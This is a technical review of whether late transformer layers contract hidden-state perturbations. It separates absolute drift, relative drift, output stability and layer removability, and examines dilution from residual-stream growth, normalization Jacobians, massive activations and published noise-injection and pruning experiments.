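# Perturbation propagation and layer redundancy as evidence of late-layer stability in transformers

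## Hidden states, perturbations and the claim that late layers are stable

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It turns each piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes this vector through a series of layers, each of which changes it somewhat. The intermediate vectors are called the model's hidden states. Researchers can make a deliberate change, called a perturbation, to a hidden state partway through, let the remaining layers run, and compare the result with an unaltered run on the same text.

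Based on experiments like these, and on others that delete whole layers or parts of them, some researchers have concluded that the late layers (roughly the last third of the network) are stable. On this view, late layers pull a disturbed hidden state back toward the course it would otherwise have taken. Other researchers report that the middle layers make this correction and that the late layers drive disturbed states further apart. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "stable", which covers at least four different claims.

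### From token to prediction

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the text. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) examines Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta in which this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

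Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on each token separately. Both parts read a normalized copy of the vector, rescaled to a standard size, and both add their output to the original. If h(l) is the hidden state that enters layer l, and f_l is everything that layer l computes, then

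h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

The term f_l(h(l)) is the layer's update. The residual stream is the vector that runs through the whole network and collects these updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) prefers this name to "embedding" because it stresses the additive structure. The stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and it does no processing of its own. The paper concludes that information in the stream persists unless another layer actively deletes it. A disturbance added to the stream likewise stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

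Because attention connects the tokens, h(l) in the equation strictly stands for the vectors of all tokens. A perturbation at one token can spread to the tokens after it, so a researcher who follows only the perturbed position may miss part of the effect.

After the last layer, number L, the model normalizes the hidden state one final time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so the multiplication yields one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the sum:

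next-token probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(h(L))).

Only the vector at the last position in the text enters this formula. Its length hardly matters, because the final normalization removes it.

### Depth as time, and where the picture breaks down

The update equation has the form of a discrete dynamical system, in which a rule carries a state from one step to the next. The layer number can therefore be read as time and the sequence of hidden states as a trajectory. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes each layer as one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, with tokens as particles and attention as the force between them. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, also treat depth as discrete time. They describe each layer locally by its Jacobian, the matrix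 of derivatives that describes how the layer transforms a very small perturbation.

The claim that late layers are stable concerns only depth, which is one of several things that can count as time in a language model. Farid counts three "clocks": the layers, the steps of training, and the tokens the model generates. *Chaos in reason* (2026) separates the "vertical" path of one token through the layers from the "horizontal" path of the newest token across generation steps. The two are easily confused. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) defines its basins of attraction over generation steps, with each sampled token fed back into the model, but then explains them by the "restoring dynamics of subsequent layers". Evidence about generation does not carry over to depth in this way, because generation runs the same network repeatedly, while a single pass runs each layer once.

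Even for depth, the attractor picture has two limits. The first is that every layer has its own weights. In the textbook case, a system applies the same map repeatedly, and an attractor is a set of states toward which this map draws all nearby states. For example, the resting position of a pendulum with friction is an attractor, and the starting positions that lead to it form its basin of attraction. A transformer applies a different map at each layer, which makes the system "non-autonomous". Layer 21 will generally change a state that layer 20 leaves unchanged, so the state toward which nearby states are drawn shifts from layer to layer.

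The other limit is the small number of steps. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, GPT-3 has 96, and Farid puts the usual range at 6 to about 100. Attractors are defined by long-run behavior, which a system that stops after so few steps doesn't have.

*Pullback and forward attractors of contractive difference equations* (Huynh and Kalkan, 2022) uses two definitions of an attractor for a sequence of changing maps. A forward attractor is defined with the starting step fixed as the final step goes to infinity, and a pullback attractor with the final step fixed as the starting step goes to minus infinity. The definitions coincide when all maps are the same. Neither limit exists in a network with a first and a last layer, so "attractor" needs a qualification whenever it refers to depth.

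One option is to define a basin by the output its states produce. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) call a set of states a basin if they lead to the same output, or at least the same output distribution. They note that this is a finite-horizon notion, tied to the remaining layers, and not an attractor basin in the strict sense. The definition is workable, but two states can share an output while remaining far apart.

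*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses the phrase "attractor-like dynamics" more loosely, for the convergence of prompts with related meanings. The evidence comes from comparing different inputs, not from disturbing a state. Related prompts could converge because the layers compute similar things for them, even if the layers don't tend to remove an arbitrary disturbance.

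### Contraction and expansion

Contraction is the more useful concept for a finite network, because it makes sense for a single step. Take a map F, which for layer l would be F_l(h) = h + f_l(h), and choose a way to measure distance, written ‖·‖. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number λ for which

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

If λ is below one, F is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two states to at most λ times its previous value. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, recall that, by Banach's theorem, all trajectories converge exponentially fast to one common fixed point when such a map is applied repeatedly. This result requires the same map at every step, so a single contracting layer only implies that distances shrink in that layer.

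A Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all states, including those that no text would ever produce. Experiments work with a local version. For a given hidden state h and a perturbation δ, the growth factor is

r = ‖F(h + δ) − F(h)‖ / ‖δ‖.

The layer contracts this perturbation if r is below one and expands it if r is above one. The same layer can contract some perturbations and expand others, as does a map that halves the first coordinate of a vector and doubles the second. The statement "layer 28 contracts" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which perturbations, and of what size.

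A stack of layers is a composition of maps, F_b ∘ … ∘ F_a, whose Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Three layers with constants of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.9 give a product of about 0.76, so the stack contracts even if one layer expands. Huynh and Kalkan extend this to an infinite sequence of different maps. If the product over every window of some fixed length stays below one by a fixed margin, and a further boundedness condition holds, a single trajectory attracts all others.

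Layers that can each expand perturbations may still shrink them when combined. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.25, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and the product of the constants is 4, but together the layers halve every perturbation. Layer-by-layer figures can therefore make a stack look expansive when it is not, because the next layer may not stretch the same directions as the previous one.

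Whether late layers appear stable depends on the chosen measure of distance. *Contracting dynamical systems in Banach spaces* (2021) covers the general case, in which a well-behaved change of coordinates preserves the long-run rate of contraction, up to a constant factor at the start, but can alter the rate at each step. The constant factor would be irrelevant over thousands of steps, but over 32 layers it may determine whether two states end up closer together or farther apart. If distances shrink by 5 per cent per layer in one measure, about 19 per cent of the original distance is left after 32 layers. In a second measure, whose ratio to the first can vary by a factor of ten, the same two states could end up almost twice as far apart as they began.

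### Four meanings of "stable"

The most literal reading of late-layer stability is that absolute drift shrinks. Absolute drift is the Euclidean distance between the perturbed and unperturbed hidden states at a given layer. When it falls from one layer to the next, the later layer has contracted that perturbation, pulling the perturbed state back toward the unperturbed one.

Many studies instead report relative drift, which is absolute drift divided by the length of the unperturbed hidden state. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative measure because hidden states grow substantially with depth, which makes raw errors at different layers hard to compare. But relative drift can also fall because the hidden state has grown, without anything correcting the disturbance. This effect is known as dilution. For example, if absolute drift doubles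 from 1 to 2 while the length of the hidden state grows from 10 to 40, relative drift drops from 10 to 5 per cent, even though the perturbed and unperturbed states have moved further apart.

"Stable" can also mean that the output hardly changes. To test this, researchers compare next-token probabilities, the top-ranked token or some score derived from them, and ignore the hidden states between the perturbation and the output. If a perturbed final state is exactly twice the unperturbed one, relative drift is 100 per cent but the prediction is the same, because the final normalization removes the difference in length. Conversely, absolute drift may halve, but the top-ranked token can still change if the remaining drift points in the direction that separates the two leading tokens.

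Finally, late layers may count as stable because single layers can be removed with little loss. Removing layer l means setting h(l+1) = h(l), so that its update is never added to the stream. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) treats research on this redundancy as complementary to research on dynamics. Being removable is a separate property from shrinking perturbations. A layer whose update is always zero can be removed without any loss, but it leaves every perturbation the same size. A layer could also shrink every perturbation and still write information that the model needs.

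Studies sometimes combine these meanings. For example, *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) adds noise to hidden states in one test, removes layers in another, and tracks the same output score, the "decision margin", in both. This makes the tests comparable, but neither measures whether hidden states approach each other.

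The main kinds of experiment relate to the four claims as follows.

| Experiment | What the researcher does | Which claim it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Adds a random vector to a hidden state and follows the difference through later layers | Absolute or relative drift, depending on the chosen measure |
| Jacobians and finite-time Lyapunov exponents | Computes how layers stretch very small perturbations, and the average logarithmic growth rate over a fixed number of layers | Absolute drift, in the limit of very small perturbations |
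| Activation patching | Replaces a hidden state, wholly or partly, with one from another run | Change in the output |
| Deleting, swapping or reordering layers | Runs the model with a layer missing or in a different place | Removability for deletion; tolerance of a changed order for swaps |
| Removing a component and watching for compensation | Disables an attention head or other part and compares the loss with its direct contribution | Change in the output, including the response of later layers |

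Of the methods listed, only noise injection and Jacobians directly compare distances between hidden states. Their results can differ because a layer may respond differently to large and very small perturbations. The other methods at best support inferences about distances. Deleting a layer, for example, perturbs the input to later layers by the size of the missing update. If the output changes little, the update may have been small or irrelevant, or later layers may have compensated for its absence.

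### Why the distinction matters for interpreting models

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts) describes understanding a model roughly as being able to predict how a change to the input or the model would affect the output. Much of the work on model internals follows this approach. Researchers change a hidden state and infer from the effect what the state was for. The inference depends on what later layers do with the change. If patching a late hidden state leaves the answer intact, the state may contain nothing relevant to the answer, the unembedding may ignore the direction of the change, the change may have been too small relative to the norm of the residual stream, or later layers may have cancelled it. Only cancellation is contraction, and it is the one case in which the null result provides little evidence about what the original state contained.

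A researcher who steers a model by adding a vector to its hidden states can overcome dilution with a larger vector, but layers that contract perturbations may also remove part of the larger vector. Researchers who read hidden states directly, for instance with a probe (a small classifier trained on them), cannot rely on a stable output, because a perturbation that leaves the model's answer unchanged may still change the probe's prediction.

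The distinction between diluting an error and cancelling it matters less for compressing a model. Jing and colleagues use the ratio of final to initial relative drift to decide how heavily to prune each layer, and a diluted error can be as harmless for pruning as a cancelled one. The distinction matters much more for explaining what the network has learned. Dilution requires only that the residual stream grows, while a fall in absolute drift requires updates that depend on the disturbance and point against it.

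## How residual connections and normalization change a perturbation

The architecture alone explains part of what happens to a perturbation. The residual connection, or skip path, is the addition that carries the stream from one layer to the next. When the stream grows with depth, as it does in most language models, this addition and the normalization of each layer's input are enough to cause dilution. An experiment is evidence of correction only if this dilution can't fully explain its result.

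### The skip path

Take a hidden state h and a perturbed copy h + δ. A layer turns them into h + f(h) and h + δ + f(h + δ). Subtracting one from the other gives the new drift:

δ′ = δ + Δ, where Δ = f(h + δ) − f(h).

The skip path carries the perturbation δ forward unchanged, and the layer adds Δ, the difference between its updates in the perturbed and unperturbed runs. If the two updates are the same, Δ is zero and the perturbation has the same length after the layer as before it.

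The squared length of the new drift is

‖δ′‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2 δ·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

The last term is never negative, so the layer shrinks the perturbation only if Δ points far enough against δ that the cosine of the angle between them is less than −‖Δ‖ / (2‖δ‖).

Suppose Δ is a tenth as long as δ. If Δ points directly opposite δ, the perturbation shrinks by 10 per cent. If Δ is at a right angle to δ, the perturbation grows by about 0.5 per cent. It shrinks only if the cosine between Δ and δ is below −0.05, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions the cosine between two random vectors is typically only about 0.016 in size. Layers that respond to a perturbation in unrelated directions will therefore expand it slowly, by about 17 per cent over 32 layers at this rate, and it will contract only if the weights produce a response that opposes it.

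### The Jacobian of normalization

Most current models use a form of normalization known as RMSNorm. For a vector h with d entries, it computes

norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

The result always has length √d. Models also multiply each entry by a learned scale, which the formula omits because the next weight matrix can absorb it. LayerNorm, the older variant, first subtracts the mean of the entries and otherwise works the same way.

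The Jacobian follows from the product rule. Differentiating h while holding 1/‖h‖ fixed gives I/‖h‖, where I is the identity matrix. Differentiating 1/‖h‖ gives −hᵀ/‖h‖³, which contributes −hhᵀ/‖h‖³. Together:

J_norm = (√d / ‖h‖) · (I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²).

The bracket is a projection that removes the part of a perturbation parallel to h and keeps the perpendicular part. The parallel part drops out because it changes only the length of h, which normalization discards. The factor in front divides what remains by the length of h, because a perpendicular step of a given size turns a long vector by a smaller angle than a short one.

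Attention and the MLP each have their own normalization and their own skip path. If g stands for either of them, the Jacobian of that half of the layer is

J = I + J_g · J_norm,

and the Jacobian of the whole layer is the product of the two halves.

A perturbation along h therefore does not change the normalized vector that attention and the MLP receive, so their output cannot counteract it. *Chaos in reason* points out that the identity branch preserves exactly the component that the projection removes. Later layers can respond to the perturbation only after other updates have turned the hidden state away from the perturbation's direction.

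The length of h matters just as much. Doubling h leaves norm(h), and therefore the update, unchanged, but it halves J_norm, so the same small perturbation changes the update by half as much. As h grows, J approaches the identity and the growth factor r approaches one rather than zero, because the update responds too weakly to the perturbation to amplify or cancel it.

*Chaos in reason* measured Jacobians of attention and the MLP in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that both can amplify perturbations at every layer. It describes normalization as counteracting this amplification by shrinking the perturbations. That is true only of the normalized copy that attention and the MLP read, because the residual stream itself bypasses the normalization.

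A hidden state with a larger norm makes a layer's update less sensitive to perturbation if the layer's weights are held fixed. A later layer may have larger weights or a larger learned scale, which can make it as sensitive as an earlier layer despite its larger input. Growth of the residual stream therefore tends to bring later layers closer to the identity, but the extent to which this happens in a real model has to be measured.

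### How fast the residual stream grows

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers an argument for why the residual stream grows. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length one, the squared lengths add up in expectation, so the stream has a length of about √L after L layers. To overwrite what is already there, the next layer would need an update of roughly that length. Training can therefore favor larger outputs in later layers. The paper suggests that these larger outputs come from the learned scale in the normalization, because regularization keeps the weights small.

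If the updates grow in proportion to the residual stream, the stream's length grows exponentially. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, measured this growth in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers. They divided the length of each token's hidden state by the length of its embedding, took logarithms and averaged over tokens. The resulting curve has two nearly straight stretches. The length grows by a factor of about 1.32 per layer from layer 0 to layer 9, and by about 1.08 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38, which amounts to an eightfold increase over the second stretch. The length falls at the last layer, which the paper attributes to an attention output that points against the final state.

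The published curve comes from a single input, "Cats are animals", though the authors report the same pattern for others. Updates of very different sizes could also produce an increase of 8 per cent per layer. An update in the direction of h would need to be 8 per cent of the stream's length, while one at right angles to h would need to be about 41 per cent.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems and measured the length of each update relative to the residual stream. This ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again in the last few layers.

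One proposed explanation for the drop is that normalization gives every layer an input of the same size, so before training every layer's update has the same expected length, even as the residual stream grows. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this.

The direction of the updates changes at about the same depth. In much of the first half, updates tend to point against the existing stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. From the middle onward, they tend to point along it. Such updates lengthen the stream without changing its direction much, so they reduce relative drift even if they are identical in the perturbed and unperturbed runs. A layer can erase much of the stream and leave a perturbation unchanged, so the cosine between an update and h can't replace the cosine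 between Δ and δ.

Updates grow in the last few layers, so these layers can contract or expand a perturbation more than layers with small updates can. The architecture alone therefore predicts least about how a perturbation changes in the last few layers, which are the ones most in dispute.

### Why deep layers approach the identity

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that the growth of the stream makes many deep layers ineffective. The analysis concerns pre-norm transformers, the standard design described above. A post-norm transformer instead normalizes the stream itself after every addition, so the stream's length cannot build up.

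The proof treats hidden states and weights as independent, normally distributed random variables with mean zero. Under this assumption, the variance σ² of the hidden state's entries grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. The size of the Jacobian from the first layer to the last then stays below a product with one factor for each layer:

∏ (1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²),

where A and B are constants. The 1 comes from the skip path, and the other terms come from attention and the MLP. If the variance grows exponentially, these terms vanish so quickly that the product stays below a fixed number however many layers the network has. If the variance grows only linearly, the bound keeps rising with depth. The paper concludes that with fast growth, the deeper layers of a very deep network behave almost like an identity map, which returns its input unchanged.

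This result limits how much a perturbation can grow, but does not show that it shrinks. Every factor in the bound is at least one, so a stack that leaves the length of every perturbation unchanged would also satisfy the bound. Shrinking would require trained weights whose response opposes the perturbation, and the independence assumption excludes this.

The paper's experiments give more direct evidence that the Jacobian approaches the identity. Heat maps of the Jacobians of LLaMA2-7B show the off-diagonal entries shrinking with depth. However, the maps are averaged over tokens, so entries that are positive for some tokens and negative for others cancel, and the Jacobian at a single token may be further from the identity than the average is. In LLaMA2-13B, the angle between hidden states at different depths approaches zero over the last third of the network, which shows that the updates there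 barely change the direction of the residual stream but not how they respond to a perturbation.

Sun and colleagues trained two small models, with 130 million parameters each, that differ only in where normalization is placed. The deep layers produce nearly identical directions in the pre-norm model, while the early layers do so in the post-norm model. This is the best evidence that normalization causes the similarity.

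Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained pre-norm models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and otherwise the same architecture. The Frobenius norm of J − I, the root of the sum of its squared entries, fell with depth. This norm doesn't distinguish shrinking from stretching, because it has the same value whether a layer shrinks or stretches every perturbation by 10 per cent.

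The same study replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10 per cent. The useful share fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer model, though a table in the paper gives a larger fall, from 12 of 12 layers to 18 of 32. A linear layer can contract perturbations strongly, so a low useful share is compatible with contraction. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports late layers with weak effects in seven families of protein models as well.

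It is unclear whether variance growth is the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues proposed a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized vector at layer l by 1/√l. They report slower variance growth, better training and a larger contribution from deep layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tried the same remedy and found no discernible improvement in the use of depth. Interventions in the later layers of its scaled models had smaller downstream effects. The results may differ because the remedy has two opposing effects on the Jacobian. It keeps the norm of the residual stream smaller, which makes each update more sensitive to a perturbation, but it also multiplies the derivative of the normalized vector by 1/√l, which makes the update less sensitive.

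### Dilution in numbers

Consider a network in which the updates ignore the perturbation completely. Let h have length 1 at the point of injection, and let δ have length 0.5 and stand at a right angle to h. The cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed states is then

1 / √(1² + 0.5²) = 0.894.

Now let h grow eightfold, about as much as Li and colleagues measured between layers 10 and 38, while δ stays as it is and remains at a right angle to h. The cosine similarity becomes

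8 / √(8² + 0.5²) = 0.998.

Absolute drift is 0.5 throughout, but relative drift has fallen from 50 to about 6 per cent, and the angle between the two states from 27 to less than 4 degrees. Plotted against depth, these two declines look like a smooth recovery, even though the absolute drift is unchanged.

Cosine similarity can rise even while the layers expand the perturbation. If every layer expands it by 5 per cent, absolute drift almost quadruples over 28 layers, from 0.5 to about 1.96, but cosine similarity still rises from 0.894 to 0.971.

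Dilution reduces a perturbation's influence on the next update and on the prediction, because attention, the MLP and the unembedding all read normalized vectors. It would be reasonable to measure distance between normalized states and describe dilution as contraction, but that description would apply to any network whose residual stream grows, including one with random weights.

Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it ignores perturbations along h. If a perturbation doubles h, the perturbed state still has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the original.

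### A few tokens with very large activations

So far, h has been the vector of a single token. Some measurements instead take one norm over the vectors of all tokens in a text, which a few very large entries can dominate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found entries of up to 2,622 in hidden states of LLaMA2-7B whose median entry has a size of about 0.2. These large entries occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Their values barely depend on the text, and replacing them with their average leaves the model's performance intact, although setting them to zero destroys it.

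The phenomenon is still common. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 24 recent models and found that 20 met the 2024 definition, which requires an entry above 100 and more than about 1,000 times the median. The largest entries ranged from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to almost 700,000 in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the residual connection alone maintains massive activations through the middle of the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or a few late blocks then cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of layer 31 does this. The cancelled vector is nearly fixed and present in every run, and subtracting the same vector from the perturbed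 and unperturbed states leaves the distance between them unchanged.

Relative drift can jump when a late layer cancels the massive activations, even if absolute drift stays the same. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, of which the first has a hidden state of length 3,000 and the others have length 20. A researcher perturbs one of the ordinary tokens by 10, which is half its length. The norm over the whole sequence is about 3,007, so relative drift is 0.3 per cent. If a late layer then brings the first token down to length 20 as well, the sequence norm falls to 200 and relative drift rises to 5 per cent, although absolute drift is still 10. The late layer appears to expand the perturbation fifteenfold, and the middle of the network appears very stable. The opposite error occurs in the early layer where the massive activations arise, which appears to shrink the perturbation.

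Real models come close to this example. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that between layers 5 and 15 of Pythia 410M, a small open model, the norm of the first token nearly equals the norm of the whole sequence. Over the last 15 per cent of depth in the models they studied, the ratio of the first token's norm to that of the other tokens drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10. They attribute this mostly to growth in the other tokens' norms, which would also dilute perturbations at those tokens.

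The size of the distortion and the layers where it appears depend on the model family. Chen and colleagues describe a sudden jump followed by a long plateau in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, but a gradual rise, often peaking in later layers, in Qwen3.5 and Gemma.

With d = 4,096, the factor √d/‖h‖ is 3.2 for a token vector of length 20 and 0.02 for a first-token vector of length 3,000, so noise of the same absolute size has about 150 times less influence on the normalized vector at the first token. Averaging over positions without separating out such tokens combines two very different sensitivities.

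### Recording the last hidden state

Some libraries return a list of hidden states in which the last entry is the state after the final normalization, while all earlier entries come straight from the residual stream. The two kinds of state have different scales, so comparing them makes a change caused by the normalization look like an effect of the last layer.

For example, suppose the last layer of a model with d = 4,096 produces a hidden state of length 512 with a drift of 40 at a right angle to it. RMSNorm, without its learned scale, shortens the state to 64 and the drift to about 5. A plot of absolute drift then shows an eightfold contraction at the last layer, where a reader would look for late-layer stability. If the state were shorter than 64 before normalization, the plot would show expansion instead.

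Relative drift barely changes in this example, but normalization can still affect it. The normalization removes any part of the drift along h, and the learned scale stretches some dimensions more than others. Recording the last layer's output before the final normalization avoids both effects. Chen and colleagues treat the hidden states and the output of the final normalization as separate quantities, so the two aren't confused.

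### What a study needs to report

Relative drift changes from one layer to the next for two reasons, and logarithms separate them:

ln(relative drift after / relative drift before) = ln r − ln(‖h(l+1)‖ / ‖h(l)‖).

The first term on the right is the layer's effect on the perturbation, and the second is growth of the stream. At the rate Li and colleagues measured, the second term is about 0.075 per layer. A fall in relative drift of about 7 per cent per layer is then what the skip path produces by itself, and only a faster fall indicates contraction. To let readers make this comparison, a study should report:

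- **Absolute drift at every layer**, for each token separately and before the final normalization.
- **The length of the unperturbed hidden state** at the same layers and tokens. Together with absolute drift, this is enough to distinguish contraction from dilution.
- **The parts of the drift along h and at right angles to it**, because attention and the MLP at that layer can respond only to the second part.
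- **The product δ·Δ and the length of Δ**, which show whether a layer's update opposes the perturbation.
- **The size and position of the perturbation**, including whether the token carries massive activations.

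## Injecting noise and tracking it through the layers

Noise injection is the most direct test of late-layer stability, because the researcher knows the exact perturbation and can measure the distance between the original and perturbed hidden states at every later layer. The published experiments share a basic procedure but differ in where, how strongly and in which direction they perturb the model, and these choices explain some of their apparent disagreements.

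### The procedure

1. Choose the injection layer. A perturbation to the output of layer 24 tests layers 25 onward, not layer 24 itself.
2. Choose a direction. Many researchers use Gaussian noise, in which every entry is an independent, normally distributed number. Others use a direction with a known meaning, or lengthen or shorten the hidden state itself.
3. Choose a size, usually as a fraction of the hidden state's length.
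4. Choose which tokens to disturb: one, several or all of them.
5. Run the model twice on the same text, once with the perturbation and once without.
6. Subtract the two hidden states at every later layer and record the length of the difference.
7. Repeat with other texts and fresh noise.

The direction of a perturbation matters because normalization discards the hidden state's length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) separates the effects of direction and length by comparing perturbations of equal size, some that turn the hidden state and others that only change its length. It perturbs layers 8 to 15 and repeats each test with five random seeds.

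The size of the noise depends on what the researcher scales it to. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026), a study of networks that run the same block several times, scales it to each token separately by adding ρ · RMS(v) · z to the token's vector v. Here RMS(v) is the root mean square of v's entries, z is Gaussian noise and ρ sets the relative size. The study then compares the final states before the last normalization, which avoids the recording problem described earlier.

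Jing and colleagues scale the noise to the norm of the whole sequence instead. This matters in LLaMA-2-7B, their main example, because its first token carries massive activations. If a text has 2,048 tokens, and the first hidden state has length 3,000 while the others have length 20, the sequence norm is about 3,130. Noise with a nominal size of 1 per cent then has a total length of 31, or 0.69 per token. That is 3.5 per cent of the length of an ordinary token's hidden state but only 0.02 per cent of the first token's.

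### Drift in proportion to the perturbation

An early use of the method was to study how tokens influence each other, not to measure stability. In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) multiplied the embedding of a single token by 1 − ε in GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The test texts were sequences of 64 random tokens, each repeated once.

For ε below about 0.1, the final drift was proportional to ε in all three models. In Gemma-2-2B, Luick also checked the layers in between and found that doubling the perturbation doubled the drift at every depth. In this range, a layer's growth factor does not depend on the size of the perturbation.

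Cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity, grew with ε² instead, because a small drift δ at a right angle to the hidden state h produces a cosine distance of approximately ‖δ‖² / (2‖h‖²). Luick found that the drift was nearly at a right angle throughout Gemma-2-2B, except in the first layer. Because the drift is squared, any recovery looks larger in cosine distance than in relative drift. If relative drift falls fivefold, from 50 to 10 per cent, cosine distance falls about 21-fold, from 0.106 to 0.005.

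*Chaos in reason* reports the same proportionality in its 28-layer DeepSeek model. The researchers perturbed the embedding of a single token and tracked the length of the difference through the network. This length grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and fell in the last layers. A 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model from Microsoft behaved the same way.

On the plateau, drift was proportional to the initial perturbation raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the perturbation multiplied the drift by 1.99. A product of Jacobians predicts an exponent of exactly one, so these perturbations were small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

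The late fall in drift is the best evidence for contraction from any of the noise experiments. Because drift is measured in absolute terms, growth of the residual stream cannot produce this fall. The main doubt is whether the last state was recorded before or after the final normalization. *Chaos in reason* describes the hidden states as taken after each transformer block, which would put the last one before the normalization, but does not mention how the software handled that step. Recording the last state after normalization could distort the final point of the curve, but it could not explain a decline over several layers.

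The paper attributes the fall in drift to the network "committing to a sharper next-token distribution". The perturbation experiment does not test this explanation, because it does not relate the fall to the sharpness of the predictions. The exponent also comes from the plateau, so the proportional response in the last layers is an extrapolation, though Luick's result for Gemma-2-2B makes it plausible.

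### Noise that grows or shrinks depending on its size

Jing and colleagues found a very different dependence on size. They added Gaussian noise to the output of one layer at a time in LLaMA-2-7B, across all tokens, and recorded relative drift and cosine distance at every later layer. They chose a relative noise size of 0.01 to match the errors caused by pruning, which compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero.

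At this size, noise injected at early layers grew, while noise injected at middle and late layers mostly shrank. Results could differ substantially between layers only a few positions apart. The researchers then reduced the noise to 0.0001 and injected it at layers 1, 12 and 24. Relative drift rose steadily with depth in all three cases, including those where the larger noise had shrunk. They concluded that this shrinking, which they call absorption, occurs only for large perturbations.

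They consider nonlinearity the most plausible mechanism. Small noise would grow because the product of the Jacobians expands it. Larger noise would change the normalization, shift the attention weights and push activation functions into their flat regions. Together, these effects would return the state to the range it occupied during training.

To summarize each layer, Jing and colleagues define the ratio

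r_l = average of (relative drift at the last layer / relative drift at injection layer l).

A value below one means that the layers after l, taken together, absorb the noise, and a value above one means that they amplify it. A low r_24 therefore reflects layers 25 to 32, even though the paper describes it as the response of layer 24. Noise from layer 1 passes through those same layers and still ends up larger in relative terms. Either the early layers amplify it by more than the later ones can absorb, or they turn it into directions that the later layers do not absorb.

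Dilution could account for at least part of the absorption. Suppose the hidden states grow by 8 per cent per layer, as Li and colleagues measured in a Qwen model, and no layer responds to the noise. Noise injected at layer 12 would have a ratio of 0.21 at layer 32, and noise injected at layer 24 would have a ratio of 0.54. Cosine distance would also fall, although Jing and colleagues interpret its fall as the network actively rotating the state back.

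Dilution is probably weaker than this in LLaMA-2-7B, because the massive activations dominate the sequence norm and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In the example of 2,048 tokens, doubling the norm of every ordinary token's vector raises the sequence norm by only 12 per cent. Some of the measured absorption may therefore be real contraction, but r_l does not show how much, because it combines changes in drift with changes in the sequence norm.

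Amplification of early noise is easier to interpret. Relative drift rises only if the perturbation grows faster than the residual stream, so a ratio above one normally means that absolute drift also grew. The exception is when the sequence norm falls, for instance because a late layer removes the massive activations.

#### What the pruning results add

Jing and colleagues also used r_l to improve pruning. Existing methods such as OWL and AlphaPruning set the share of weights to remove from each layer. Their correction shifts some of this pruning from layers with a high r_l to layers with a low r_l, keeping the total fixed. It caps r_l at a factor of three in either direction to limit the influence of any single layer.

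The researchers removed 70 per cent of the weights from seven models, using two pruning procedures and two allocation methods. The correction lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in 25 of the 28 combinations. In LLaMA-2-7B pruned with Wanda and OWL, perplexity fell from 30.55 to 23.19. The average reduction was 7.13 per cent.

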